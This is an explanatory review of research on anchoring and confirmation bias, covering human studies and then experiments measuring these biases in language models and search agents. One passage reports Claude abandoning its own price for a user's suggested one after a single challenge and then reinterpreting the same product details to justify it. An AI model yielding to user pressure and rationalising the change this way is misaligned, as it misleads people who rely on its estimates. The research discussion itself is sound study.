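Later researchers doubted whether the Stanford students' attitudes had changed at all. Lord and colleagues had asked the students to report their own change, and people may report the change they think they should have made. Researchers can instead compare attitudes measured before and after participants see the evidence. Guess and Coppock's 118 participants reported even larger shifts in opposite directions than the Stanford students had, but Guess and Coppock found no replication using before-and-after measurements that showed polarization. In *Effects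 of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate attitudes more extreme, but not often.

The original experiment also gave every student the same mixture of evidence, so it had no comparison group. A researcher has to vary the evidence at random to learn how much weight people give it. Guess and Coppock did this in a larger experiment, in which 686 people each read two reports. Some read two reports in favour of capital punishment, some read two against, and others read one of each or reports with no clear finding.

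According to *Errata*, a list of corrections to Guess and Coppock's article, reading two favourable reports instead of two unfavourable ones raised support for capital punishment by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and by 0.23 among opponents. Both estimates are in the direction of the evidence. Most of the change among supporters came from the unfavourable reports, each of which lowered their support by about a third of a point. Among opponents, the separate effects of favourable and unfavourable reports were too small to distinguish from chance.

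Guess and Coppock ran two further experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, and again found no sign that contrary evidence strengthened people's existing views. These results undermine the popular claim that contrary evidence usually backfires. People can consider a study poor and still give it some weight. But the results don't prove that people weigh evidence correctly, because people could change their views in the right direction but by too little.

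### When distrust is reasonable

Biased assimilation may be reasonable for the same reason that it is reasonable for a doctor to repeat a laboratory test that contradicts a well-founded diagnosis. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a drug works and thinks that any study of it is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gives the right answer, while a worthless study's result is a coin toss. She then reads a study that finds the drug does not work.

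If the drug works, only a worthless study could produce that finding, and it would do so half the time, which gives a probability of 25%. If the drug does not work, the probability is 75%, because a sound study would certainly produce the finding and a worthless one would do so half the time. Bayes' rule takes her odds that the drug works from 9:1 to

9/1 × 25/75 = 3/1

or 75%. The same calculation raises the probability that the study is worthless from 50% to 83%. If the study had found that the drug works, that probability would have fallen to 36%.

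The reader is therefore right to think much less of the contrary study than of one that agrees with her, even if their methods look identical. But she must still lower her confidence in the drug from 90% to 75%. If she reads one study of each kind and they are independent, the two cancel out and she ends up at 90%. She would end up more confident than she started only if she discounted the contrary study by more than its conflict with her belief justifies.

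The ratings in Lord and colleagues' experiment could therefore come at least partly from sound reasoning. Real polarization would be harder to defend, but the evidence for it is mostly people's own reports of how their views had changed. The experiment shows that prior beliefs affect how people judge evidence, but it doesn't show that they do so more than they should.

Wason's task avoids this problem because his answers were always correct and students had no reason to doubt them. Distrust of the experimenter therefore cannot explain why three students responded to a "no" by announcing the same rule again in different words. One had said that the middle number was the average of the outer two. After hearing this was wrong, she tried more sets of evenly spaced numbers and announced that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third.

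Misremembering a finding is also hard to defend, even if a person has good reason to distrust it. Deanna Kuhn showed children and young adults evidence about theories they held and later asked them to recall both. Nickerson reports that they tended to remember the evidence as more consistent with their theories than it had been, sometimes because they misremembered the evidence and sometimes because they misremembered the theory.

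### Fingerprint examiners

In 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron studied five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each received a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The examiners did not know they had judged the prints before. A colleague falsely described the pair as the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and asked the examiner to ignore this background and judge only the prints.

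Only one of the five examiners found a match again. Three decided that the prints came from different people, and one said there was too little information to decide. Five examiners are a very small sample, and the study had no comparison group that looked at old prints without the story. Some would have changed their minds anyway. But in a 2012 study, Ulery and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months, and the examiners repeated roughly nine in ten of their identifications. Four changes out of five is far more than we would expect from ordinary inconsistency.

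The story about Madrid was false, but the examiners had no reason to know that, and if true, it would have been strong evidence against a match. They would have been right to consider it as private individuals, but as examiners they had to report what the prints showed, so that a court could combine their finding with the rest of the evidence. If an examiner's conclusion already reflects what the police believe, a court that hears from both will count the police's belief twice, as with the copied referral note in the migraine example. Some laboratories now withhold such background information from their examiners for this reason.

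## Anchoring in language models' estimates

Anchoring is easier to test in language models than in people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, changing only one number in the prompt, without earlier answers affecting later ones. Most studies that do this find anchoring, but their results differ on how strong it is and whether more capable models show less of it. The results depend largely on what kind of number is in the prompt and how researchers score the model's estimates.

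### Measuring anchoring in a model

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) adapts two kinds of experiment originally done on people. In the first, the researchers ask the model to compare a quantity with a given figure, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then to estimate the quantity. In the second, an irrelevant sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question about the weight of a pelican. Their dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 comparison questions and 40 questions with irrelevant numbers. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to draft the questions, and human annotators kept those that models were unlikely to have memorised.

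Huang and colleagues asked each comparison question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, because a model's estimates vary from run to run. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain and the anchoring index was above 0.4. The index is the gap between the median answers divided by the gap between the anchors. For irrelevant numbers, they compared answers with and without the number and required an average difference of more than 20%. Both scores ignore direction, so a model whose estimates moved away from the anchor would also count as anchored.

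Researchers who run a model on their own computers can read the probability it calculates for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so they don't need to sample its answers. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, gave four models 100 questions, each with nine possible answers spread between a low and a high anchor. A sentence about a slot machine contained one of the anchors, and in the control prompt a row of Xs replaced the number. The researchers then averaged the nine answers, weighting each by its probability.

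For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the low anchor lowered this average by 14.1% of the distance between the anchors, and the high anchor raised it by 20.2%. If we set the distance between the anchors to 1, the anchoring index is

(0.202 − (−0.141)) / 1 ≈ 0.34

This figure is close to the 0.36 from the wheel-of-fortune experiment, although it is calculated from averages instead of medians. As in that experiment, the whole shift counts as anchoring. The same calculation gives only 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size.

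Offering only two answer options can hide anchoring. With nine options, both anchors moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers in the expected direction on 66% of questions, but with two options they did so on only 2%. Anchoring also disappeared in one of Röseler and colleagues' experiments when people chose quickly between two options.

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) also measured probabilities, in six open models. The study included alternative questions in case the models had memorised the well-known ones. Most shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied substantially between models.

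### Irrelevant numbers and possible hints

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on SynAnchors. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
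| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models anchor at least as strongly as people, whose anchoring index is typically 0.4 to 0.6. Six of the eleven models scored within or above that range, but only two scored above it. GPT-4o and both reasoning models scored below it.

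Irrelevant numbers influenced most models less often than comparisons did, and for Qwen3 the difference was very large. Some of this difference may reflect good reasoning. In one comparison, the model must decide whether the world's avocado growers use more or less than 3.65 billion cubic metres of water each year, and then estimate the amount. The true figure is 6.9 billion. People who ask such questions usually choose a number in the right region, and the anchors in SynAnchors lie between half and twice the true value, so a model that treats the number as a weak hint will often improve its estimate. The results for irrelevant numbers are therefore better evidence of bias.

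AnchorBench, a test that Borjigin and colleagues published in 2026, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model sees the same number in two versions of the prompt, once as the output of a random generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. Any shift in the model's estimate after the random number is anchoring, while a shift after the reliable one may be reasonable.

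In a negotiation, anchoring bias is harder to distinguish from a sensible response to information. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, told models acting as sellers to use anchoring in simulated price negotiations. They measured the outcome objectively and subjectively, and concluded that anchoring influences models as it does people. But an opening price, like the listing price of a house, can be informative, so a buyer who responds to it may be negotiating sensibly.

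### Larger models and reasoning models

In the SynAnchors results, the smallest models anchored most often and the reasoning models least. Size isn't the only factor, since Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are of similar size but anchored on 51% and 35% of questions. The evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring is weaker than it looks in the table. The two reasoning models were only two to five percentage points below GPT-4o. Qwen3 answered the comparison questions 30 times instead of 100, which makes a real shift harder to detect, and DeepSeek-R1 had drafted the questions. The table also has no results for either model with reasoning turned off.

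Huang and colleagues made a more direct comparison using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After each model answered, they asked it to consider how it would judge the question without any reference value, reason briefly, and answer again. This reduced the share of comparison questions that showed anchoring from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. On questions with irrelevant numbers, however, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen.

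The instruction to set the reference value aside may have produced the improvement on comparison questions, and reasoning may have added little. When the researchers simply asked the models to rethink their answers, the overall share of anchored questions rose from 34.7% to 38.4% for Llama and from 40.0% to 48.0% for Qwen.

Other studies disagree on whether reasoning models are less biased. Takenami and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Kraishan found that the reasoning version of a model was never the less biased one, but tested only five scenarios for each bias. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of about 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5 in a pricing task. The other models it tested gave the same price whatever the anchor.

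Lou and Sun's early study, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and concluded that the stronger models were consistently biased. It counted an effect whenever the answers after a high and a low hint showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, however small. A model whose answers vary little from run to run can therefore fail this test because of a tiny shift but pass Huang and colleagues' test, which counts an effect only when an index is above 0.4. Some of Lou and Sun's hints were also facts or expert opinions, which a good model should use.

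The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as anchoring. In the SynAnchors results, the more capable models were much better at ignoring plainly irrelevant numbers, but only somewhat less influenced by numbers that might be hints. The models in these comparisons all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Confidence matters more than accuracy

A model's confidence before it sees the anchor helps predict how much the anchor will change its estimate. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested six small Llama and Qwen models on 50 questions. One prompt said that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79, then asked how old Gandhi was when he died. The researchers calculated the probability that the model gave to each of nine possible ages, with and without the slot machine sentence. They defined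 confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any answer without the anchor.

The measure of the anchor's influence was half the sum of the absolute changes in the nine probabilities, which is the amount of probability that moved from some answers to others. For example, if a model first gives two answers a 50% chance each and then changes these to 30% and 70%, 20 percentage points have moved.

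An increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with a shift about four percentage points smaller. Once the researchers accounted for confidence, the accuracy of the original estimate made no detectable difference, so confident models resisted the anchor as well when they were wrong as when they were right. The result held when the researchers expanded the test to 99 questions.

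Knowledge of a subject tends to reduce anchoring in people, but in these models confidence reduced it even when the knowledge was missing. If an estimate does not change when a user adds an irrelevant number to the prompt, the user therefore has no reason to trust it more. The model may only be resistant to changing its answers, like Claude Opus 5 in the sycophancy experiments.

The link between confidence and weaker anchoring may follow partly from how probabilities work. Suppose an anchor triples the odds of one answer against another. If the model initially considers them equally likely, the probability of the favoured answer rises from 50% to 75%. If the model is initially 95% sure of the other answer, the odds of that answer fall from 19:1 to 19:3, which is still a probability of about 86%. The same change in odds moves the probability by 25 percentage points in the first case and fewer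 than nine in the second. Evidence would have the same unequal effect under Bayes' rule, so a confident model's answers may shift less even if the model is no better at recognising irrelevant numbers.

Confidence predicted the stability of answers more consistently in models with additional training, either to follow instructions or to imitate a stronger reasoning model. Owusu and Feldman found almost no relationship across the two base models combined, which had only learned to continue text. Within each base model, however, more confident answers tended to be more stable, which suggests that the two models' confidence levels were not comparable.

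High anchors had more influence than low ones. In the instruction-trained models, low anchors moved the estimate in the expected direction only 50% to 64% of the time, at best a little better than chance. Some of the shift in these models therefore looks like a general effect of adding a sentence to the prompt, which the measure cannot distinguish from anchoring.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers have also tried to find where in a model an anchor has its effect. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. In activation patching, researchers run a prompt normally and save the intermediate results. They then scramble certain words, such as the anchor, and rerun the prompt, restoring the saved results one at a time. If restoring a result brings the model's output closer to the original, that part of the computation matters for the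 answer.

Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using ten questions on which it had shown anchoring. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly before the middle layers, and usually no more than the words naming the subject of the question. They concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning it arises while the model is still processing the meaning of the words. They see a partial analogy with selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings supporting facts to mind. But the experiment shows when the anchor matters, not whether the model retrieved any such facts.

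Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman instead studied the connections between a model's components. They first estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference between prompts with and without an anchor. To check the estimates, they ran the prompt without the anchor, kept the results for the highest-ranked connections, and replaced all other results with those from the anchored prompt. If the highest-ranked connections carry most of the anchor's influence, the answer should change little.

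The highest-ranked connections passed this check. The best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, where a score near 1 means that a few connections account for nearly all of the anchor's influence. Methods that selected whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. Anchoring in these models therefore seems to depend more on particular connections than on a few faulty components.

High and low anchors acted through largely the same pathways. About two-thirds of the strongest connections were the same for both, and connections identified with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. The influence was concentrated in earlier layers in Llama models, which fits Huang and colleagues' result, but in middle and later layers in Qwen models. "Shallow" may therefore describe Llama better than it describes language models in general.

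Owusu and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions also changed which connections mattered most. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92% of the anchor's effect. When the researchers used the connections that ranked highest in the instruction-trained version, they recovered only 29%. A correction designed for one version of a model might therefore fail after further training.

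With these methods, researchers intervene in the model's computation and see what changes, rather than only observing its answers. This can show that a pathway carries an anchor's influence on the prompts tested, but the same pathway may have other uses. If the connections that carry a slot machine's number also carry a patient's blood pressure, blocking them would make the model worse at medicine. Both studies also used models with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), much smaller than the leading systems.

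### Is anchoring unavoidable?

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue that anchoring follows mathematically from the way most language models process text. Their theorem makes two assumptions about attention, the mechanism that lets a model use information from other words in its context. The first is that the weights on other words are never negative and at least one word gives positive weight to an earlier one. The second is causal masking, which prevents each word from drawing on later ones.

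The theorem states that if an anchor comes before a question, then

I(estimate; anchor | question) ≥ I_min > 0

The left side, called mutual information, measures how much we can learn from the model's estimate about which anchor it was given, if we already know the question. According to the theorem, this is always greater than zero.

Llama, Qwen and most other openly available language models satisfy both assumptions. Models that limit attention to nearby words satisfy them only within that range, and the theorem doesn't apply to models that don't use attention at all. Developers of closed models often publish too little about their designs for outsiders to check, but those models probably work similarly.

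Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the assumptions. A model that answered "27" to every question could satisfy both assumptions, yet its answers would reveal nothing about the anchor. The proof shows at most that some of the anchor's signal enters the model's intermediate results, and later steps may cancel or discard it. Mutual information also doesn't show which way the anchor moves the estimate. Wu and colleagues define anchoring as an estimate that rises with the anchor, but a model whose estimates consistently moved away from the anchor would also satisfy the inequality.

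Wu and colleagues' numerical estimate of the minimum also exceeds what is possible in an experiment with two equally likely anchors. They multiply 32 layers by an average attention weight of 0.05 and an information content of 2 nats (a nat is a unit of information) to get 3.2 nats, which they call a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate. But the model's estimate can reveal at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, about which of the two anchors it saw.

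They also tested twelve models, with 200 trials each. The paper appeared in 2026, but its models are from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 or earlier. The six anchoring rates they report range from 38% for Mistral-Large to 51% for Llama-3-70B. These rates show that anchoring was common in those models, but not that every such model has it. Several of the models in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* gave identical answers whatever the anchor. Their underlying probabilities may still have changed slightly, but a change too small to alter any answer would rarely affect a decision.

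Nothing in the design of language models guarantees that an irrelevant number in their context won't affect their estimates. Whether it does depends on their training and has to be tested.

### Suggested prices as a hard case

Outside experiments, an anchor is often someone's suggestion, which can make it hard to tell which bias caused a model's response. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to price a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. They varied the suggested price and its source, from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey, across more than 350,000 recommendations. The prompt always presented the suggestion as "the right price".

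Without a suggestion, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97. In one version of the experiment, the original prompt included the suggestion. In another, the model first gave its own price, and the user then asked whether it was sure and mentioned the suggestion. The table shows the average change for the first version and how often the model switched to exactly the suggested price after one challenge for the second.

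| Suggested to Claude / GPT | Claude: average change | GPT: average change | Claude: switched after challenge | GPT: switched after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | −$5.26 | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | −$8.30 | 83.5% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | −$4.51 | 99.6% | 25.9% |
| $65 / $58 | +$0.49 | +$3.55 | 99.8% | 65.6% |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | +$11.42 | 97.5% | 32.1% |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | +$17.76 | 63.6% | 0.8% |
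| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 | 12.6% | 0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 | 0% | 0% |

When the original prompt included a suggested price, Claude's average prices after suggestions of $52 and $78 differed by $11.79. Dividing this by the $26 gap between the suggestions gives an anchoring index of about 0.45. With suggestions of $30 and $100, the index fell to 0.14, because Claude gave less weight to prices that fitted the product badly. Claude also changed its price more when the source was more credible: a suggestion of $52 lowered its price by $7.92 if it came from McKinsey and by $2.66 if it came from an intern.

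A sensible adviser would do much the same, so the index of 0.45 combines anchoring with reasonable use of advice. Separating the two would have required a condition in which the same numbers were plainly irrelevant. GPT's increase of $5.55 after a suggestion of $1,000 is probably the clearest sign of anchoring in the experiment, since such an absurd price is almost no evidence of what a T-shirt should cost.

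When an intern suggested $58 to GPT, its average recommended price rose by $6.07 to about $63. This doesn't fit anchoring, which would have kept the price close to $58, as would deference to the intern.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef also gave the models less complete information about the product, and the suggestions had about as much influence as before. Without a suggestion, Claude's prices varied only slightly more with the poorer information, and GPT's varied less, so the missing details apparently had not made the models much less certain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how uncertainty affects anchoring, and it does not necessarily contradict Owusu and Feldman, who found more anchoring when models were less confident.

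Claude's behaviour after a challenge looks more like deference to the user than anchoring. Anchoring would usually produce a partial shift, but Claude either adopted the suggested price or stayed near its own. When the original prompt included the suggestion of $78, Claude recommended exactly that price 14.8% of the time, compared with 97.5% after a single challenge. At the plausible prices, it switched almost every time, whether the suggestion came from an intern or McKinsey. When the user kept insisting on $160, Claude had given in by the fifth challenge in 83.4% of conversations.

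However, every challenge repeated the suggested price and its source, so we cannot tell how much of the effect was due to the number and how much to the user's doubt. To help separate them, researchers could ask only "Are you sure?" or have the user present the price as her own opinion, as in Atwell and colleagues' test for sycophancy.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef call the effect confirmation bias, meaning a tendency to reinforce whatever a prompt presupposes. The term usually means favouring a hypothesis one already holds. Claude did the opposite when it dropped its own price after a challenge. In the version without a challenge, the model had not yet committed to a price and had no new evidence to search for or misread.

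Claude's explanations of its new prices come closest to confirmation bias. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 and described the T-shirt as a competitively priced premium basic. After a user mentioned that an intern had suggested $160, Claude switched to that price and used the same product details to argue that the shirt was a luxury item. It had reinterpreted the evidence to fit its new answer, but the experiment cannot show whether the reinterpretation led Claude to raise the price or only justified the increase.

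## Confirmation bias when language models test hypotheses and search for evidence

A model that only has to name a price has no evidence to look for, so its answers reveal little about confirmation bias. In other experiments, models choose their own tests, write out their reasoning, take in new facts or search documents.

### Choosing which numbers to test

In Wason's number-rule task, students mostly tried numbers that fitted their own guesses. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of the task to eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without "thinking", a long chain of thought before each reply, and counted the two versions as separate models, making eleven in all.

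Each game began with three numbers that followed a hidden rule. The model guessed the rule, proposed another set of three numbers and was told whether that set followed the rule. It repeated these steps 45 times. The starting numbers always fitted more than one rule. For −9, 55, −71, the hidden rule might be that all the numbers are odd, that the middle one is the largest, that the signs are mixed, or that at least one is a multiple of 3. Each model played 80 games, with five starting sets for each of 16 rules.

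Jhaveri and colleagues had another model turn each guess into a short program that checked whether the next set of numbers fitted the guess (a positive test) or not (a negative test). They took a low ratio of negative to positive tests as a sign of confirmation bias.

They also tried two instructions that had helped people with the same task. With Think-in-Opposites, they told the model to pick a feature of an earlier example and test a set with the opposite feature. With Dual-Goal, they replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels DAX and MED, as Tweney and colleagues had done, and asked the model to find a rule for each label.

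| Model | Negative tests per positive test | Rules found | With Think-in-Opposites | With Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.37 | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.15 | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 0.19 | 34% | 48% | 58% |
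| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 0.14 | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, thinking | 0.32 | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B, thinking | 0.36 | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Without special instructions, all eleven models used more positive tests than negative ones. Every rule GPT-4o found was its first guess, made before any testing, so its tests did not help it find any.

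Models that used more negative tests tended to find more rules, among both thinking and non-thinking models. But thinking made each Qwen3 model more successful even though the model's share of negative tests fell. The benefit of thinking must have come from something else, perhaps from drawing better conclusions from the answers.

A low ratio is also weak evidence of bias because, as Klayman and Ha pointed out, a positive test can refute a guess unless the guess is too narrow. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are very narrow, though. One rule is that all three numbers are cubes. Given 8, 27, −27, a model might instead guess that the gaps between the numbers decrease. Trying 1, 5, 6 would be a positive test, since it fits that guess, and the answer would be "no" because 5 and 6 aren't cubes. That answer would refute the guess.

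Both instructions helped the six thinking models, whose average success rose from 42% to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and to 57% with Dual-Goal. The average for the other five models rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. The study's headline figure, a rise from 42% to 56%, therefore matches only the thinking models' results. Across all eleven models, the average rose from 32% to 39%.

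The Dual-Goal instruction worked best on rules about signs. With thinking on, Qwen3-14B found the rule in one of 15 such games without the instruction and in 11 with it. On rules about odd and even numbers, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the rule in 13 of 15 games without the instruction and in eight with it.

It is less clear that the instructions worked by reducing confirmation bias. QwQ-32B found more rules with Think-in-Opposites, although its ratio barely changed. In another experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three thinking models a list of the possible rules and told them each was equally likely. Think-in-Opposites then roughly doubled the ratio for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but their success rates rose by at most two percentage points. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that this version of the task was too easy for the choice of tests to matter much.

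They also trained Qwen3-8B to imitate its own tests under Think-in-Opposites, so that it no longer needed the instruction. The trained model also did better on a different task, in which it got up to five more attempts at a competition mathematics problem after it was told its answer was wrong. It eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% before training. A similarly trained Qwen3-32B showed no reliable gain. Repeating a faulty solution resembles confirmation bias only loosely, so the improvement may reflect more varied reasoning in general.

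### Reasoning towards a favoured answer

A model may favour an answer before it has written any reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore divided the process into two stages, writing the reasoning and answering from it:

P(reasoning, answer | question) = P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

An initial belief could distort either stage. To measure this belief, Wan and colleagues had three small models answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning and recorded the probability each model gave to every option. They expressed the strength of the belief as entropy, scaled from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (all options equally likely). If a model gives two options 95% and 5%, for example, the entropy is about 0.29. Finally, they asked four stronger models which answer the written reasoning supported and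 took the majority vote.

Most of the detailed results are for Mistral-7B on questions about everyday knowledge. When its initial belief was strong, the model wrote shorter reasoning that focused on explaining one answer and gave fewer reasons to reject the others. This reasoning was also more likely to support its initial answer. At the second stage, the content of the reasoning also had less effect on the final answer. As Mistral became more confident in wrong answers, more of its errors came from the first stage, where it wrote an argument for the wrong answer.

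These are correlations, and some of them can be explained without confirmation bias. When a model is confident because a question is easy, its answer needs less explanation and there is good reason to keep it.

In a stronger test, Wan and colleagues gave OLMo2-7B reasoning written by Mistral, using only questions on which that reasoning supported an answer OLMo2 had not chosen. On the everyday-knowledge questions, OLMo2 followed Mistral's reasoning 78% of the time when its own belief was weak and 50% of the time when its belief was strong. With the roles reversed, Mistral followed OLMo2's reasoning 83% and 51% of the time. Neither model had written the reasoning it read, so the difference between weak and strong beliefs must have arisen when it answered.

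Even this doesn't prove that the models gave the arguments too little weight, because the score counts agreement with the reasoning whether or not the reasoning is correct, and a model whose confidence is justified should be harder to persuade. In Owusu and Feldman's anchoring experiments, confidence made models less susceptible to irrelevant numbers. Here it also made them less responsive to arguments, which is useful only when the initial answer is right.

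If models reason badly because they recall only facts that support their initial answers, supplying the relevant facts should increase the gain from reasoning. When Wan and colleagues did this for one set of questions, the gain roughly doubled for Mistral, from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points, and for Llama3-8B, from 2.6 to 5.7. It fell for OLMo2, from 3.5 to 2.6.

### Recognising evidence without acting on it

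Judging whether a model gives evidence enough weight requires knowing what the evidence implies. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) therefore generates puzzles about rules with exceptions, and a program works out the correct answer after every new fact. For example, a puzzle might state that atools are normally red and that Kitylu is an atool. The model should conclude that Kitylu is red, then withdraw that conclusion if told that Kitylu is an exception. The invented words prevent the model from relying on prior knowledge.

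Sadhu and colleagues looked at the moments when a model had just accepted a conclusion. They compared its accuracy after a fact that supported the conclusion with its accuracy after a fact that defeated it:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after defeating facts

They tested nine models, one of them both with and without thinking. On puzzles like the one above, the gap was 94 percentage points for GPT-5.1, which correctly withdrew its conclusion only 3.5% of the time. It was 67 points for GPT-5-mini and 9 for Gemma-4-31B. Most models had a smaller gap on a second kind of puzzle, in which members of a class inherit its properties. GPT-5.1's gap fell to 25 points and GPT-5-mini's to zero.

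The gap measures failure to revise, which isn't quite the same as confirmation bias. A model that ignored every new fact, an extreme form of conservatism, would keep answering "yes". It would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one, so its gap would be 100 points even though it treated both kinds of evidence alike.

But the models usually recognized when a new fact weakened the conclusion. After each fact, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether it strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini answered this correctly for defeating facts 95% of the time, yet gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%.

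Models' ability to recognize that a fact weakens a conclusion may be fragile. When the researchers asked about the fact's effect before asking about the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B identified a weakening fact only 26% of the time, down from 97% in the opposite order, and three other models also did much worse. Answering the question about the conclusion first had apparently helped them judge the fact. Asking models to assess the evidence before deciding made most of those tested this way less accurate on both questions.

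Thinking before answering does not reliably remove confirmation bias. It reduced Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 points to one, so the model handled defeating facts well. But in Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment, the same model with thinking had the lowest ratio of negative tests, which means it tested its guesses one-sidedly. GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, still had a large gap on the first kind of puzzle.

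### How search agents can go wrong

An agent searching for evidence can fail to retrieve the documents that contradict a hypothesis, retrieve them but not open them, or open them and still answer wrongly. The final answer doesn't show which of these happened. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded every step for ten models, including GPT-5.6 and several current Claude models.

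Xiao and Yu generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 documents of about 18 words each. Because the people and events were invented, the models could not answer from memory. The models had a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with short extracts, and a tool for opening a document in full. Xiao and Yu labelled each document in advance by the answer it supported. Other language models graded the final answers.

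They ran three experiments in these worlds, each comparing the same model in the same worlds with a different order of search results, record of earlier work, or starting hypothesis.

### Misleading evidence first

One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results contained a document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu swapped the correct and misleading documents and measured how much more often the models gave the wrong name when the misleading one came first. For comparison, they gave the models all the relevant documents in full, so that no search was needed, and again varied which came first.

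| Model | Increase in wrong answers when searching (points) | Increase with all evidence supplied (points) | No answer chosen when searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
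| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

Nine of the increases during search were statistically reliable. Fable 5 returned so many empty replies that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. When the models were given all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next showed a reliable effect.

Xiao and Yu call the effect of document order "anchoring". It fits the definition in that a document's position doesn't show whether it is true, although a model might reasonably treat a high position in a search tool's results as a sign of a better document.

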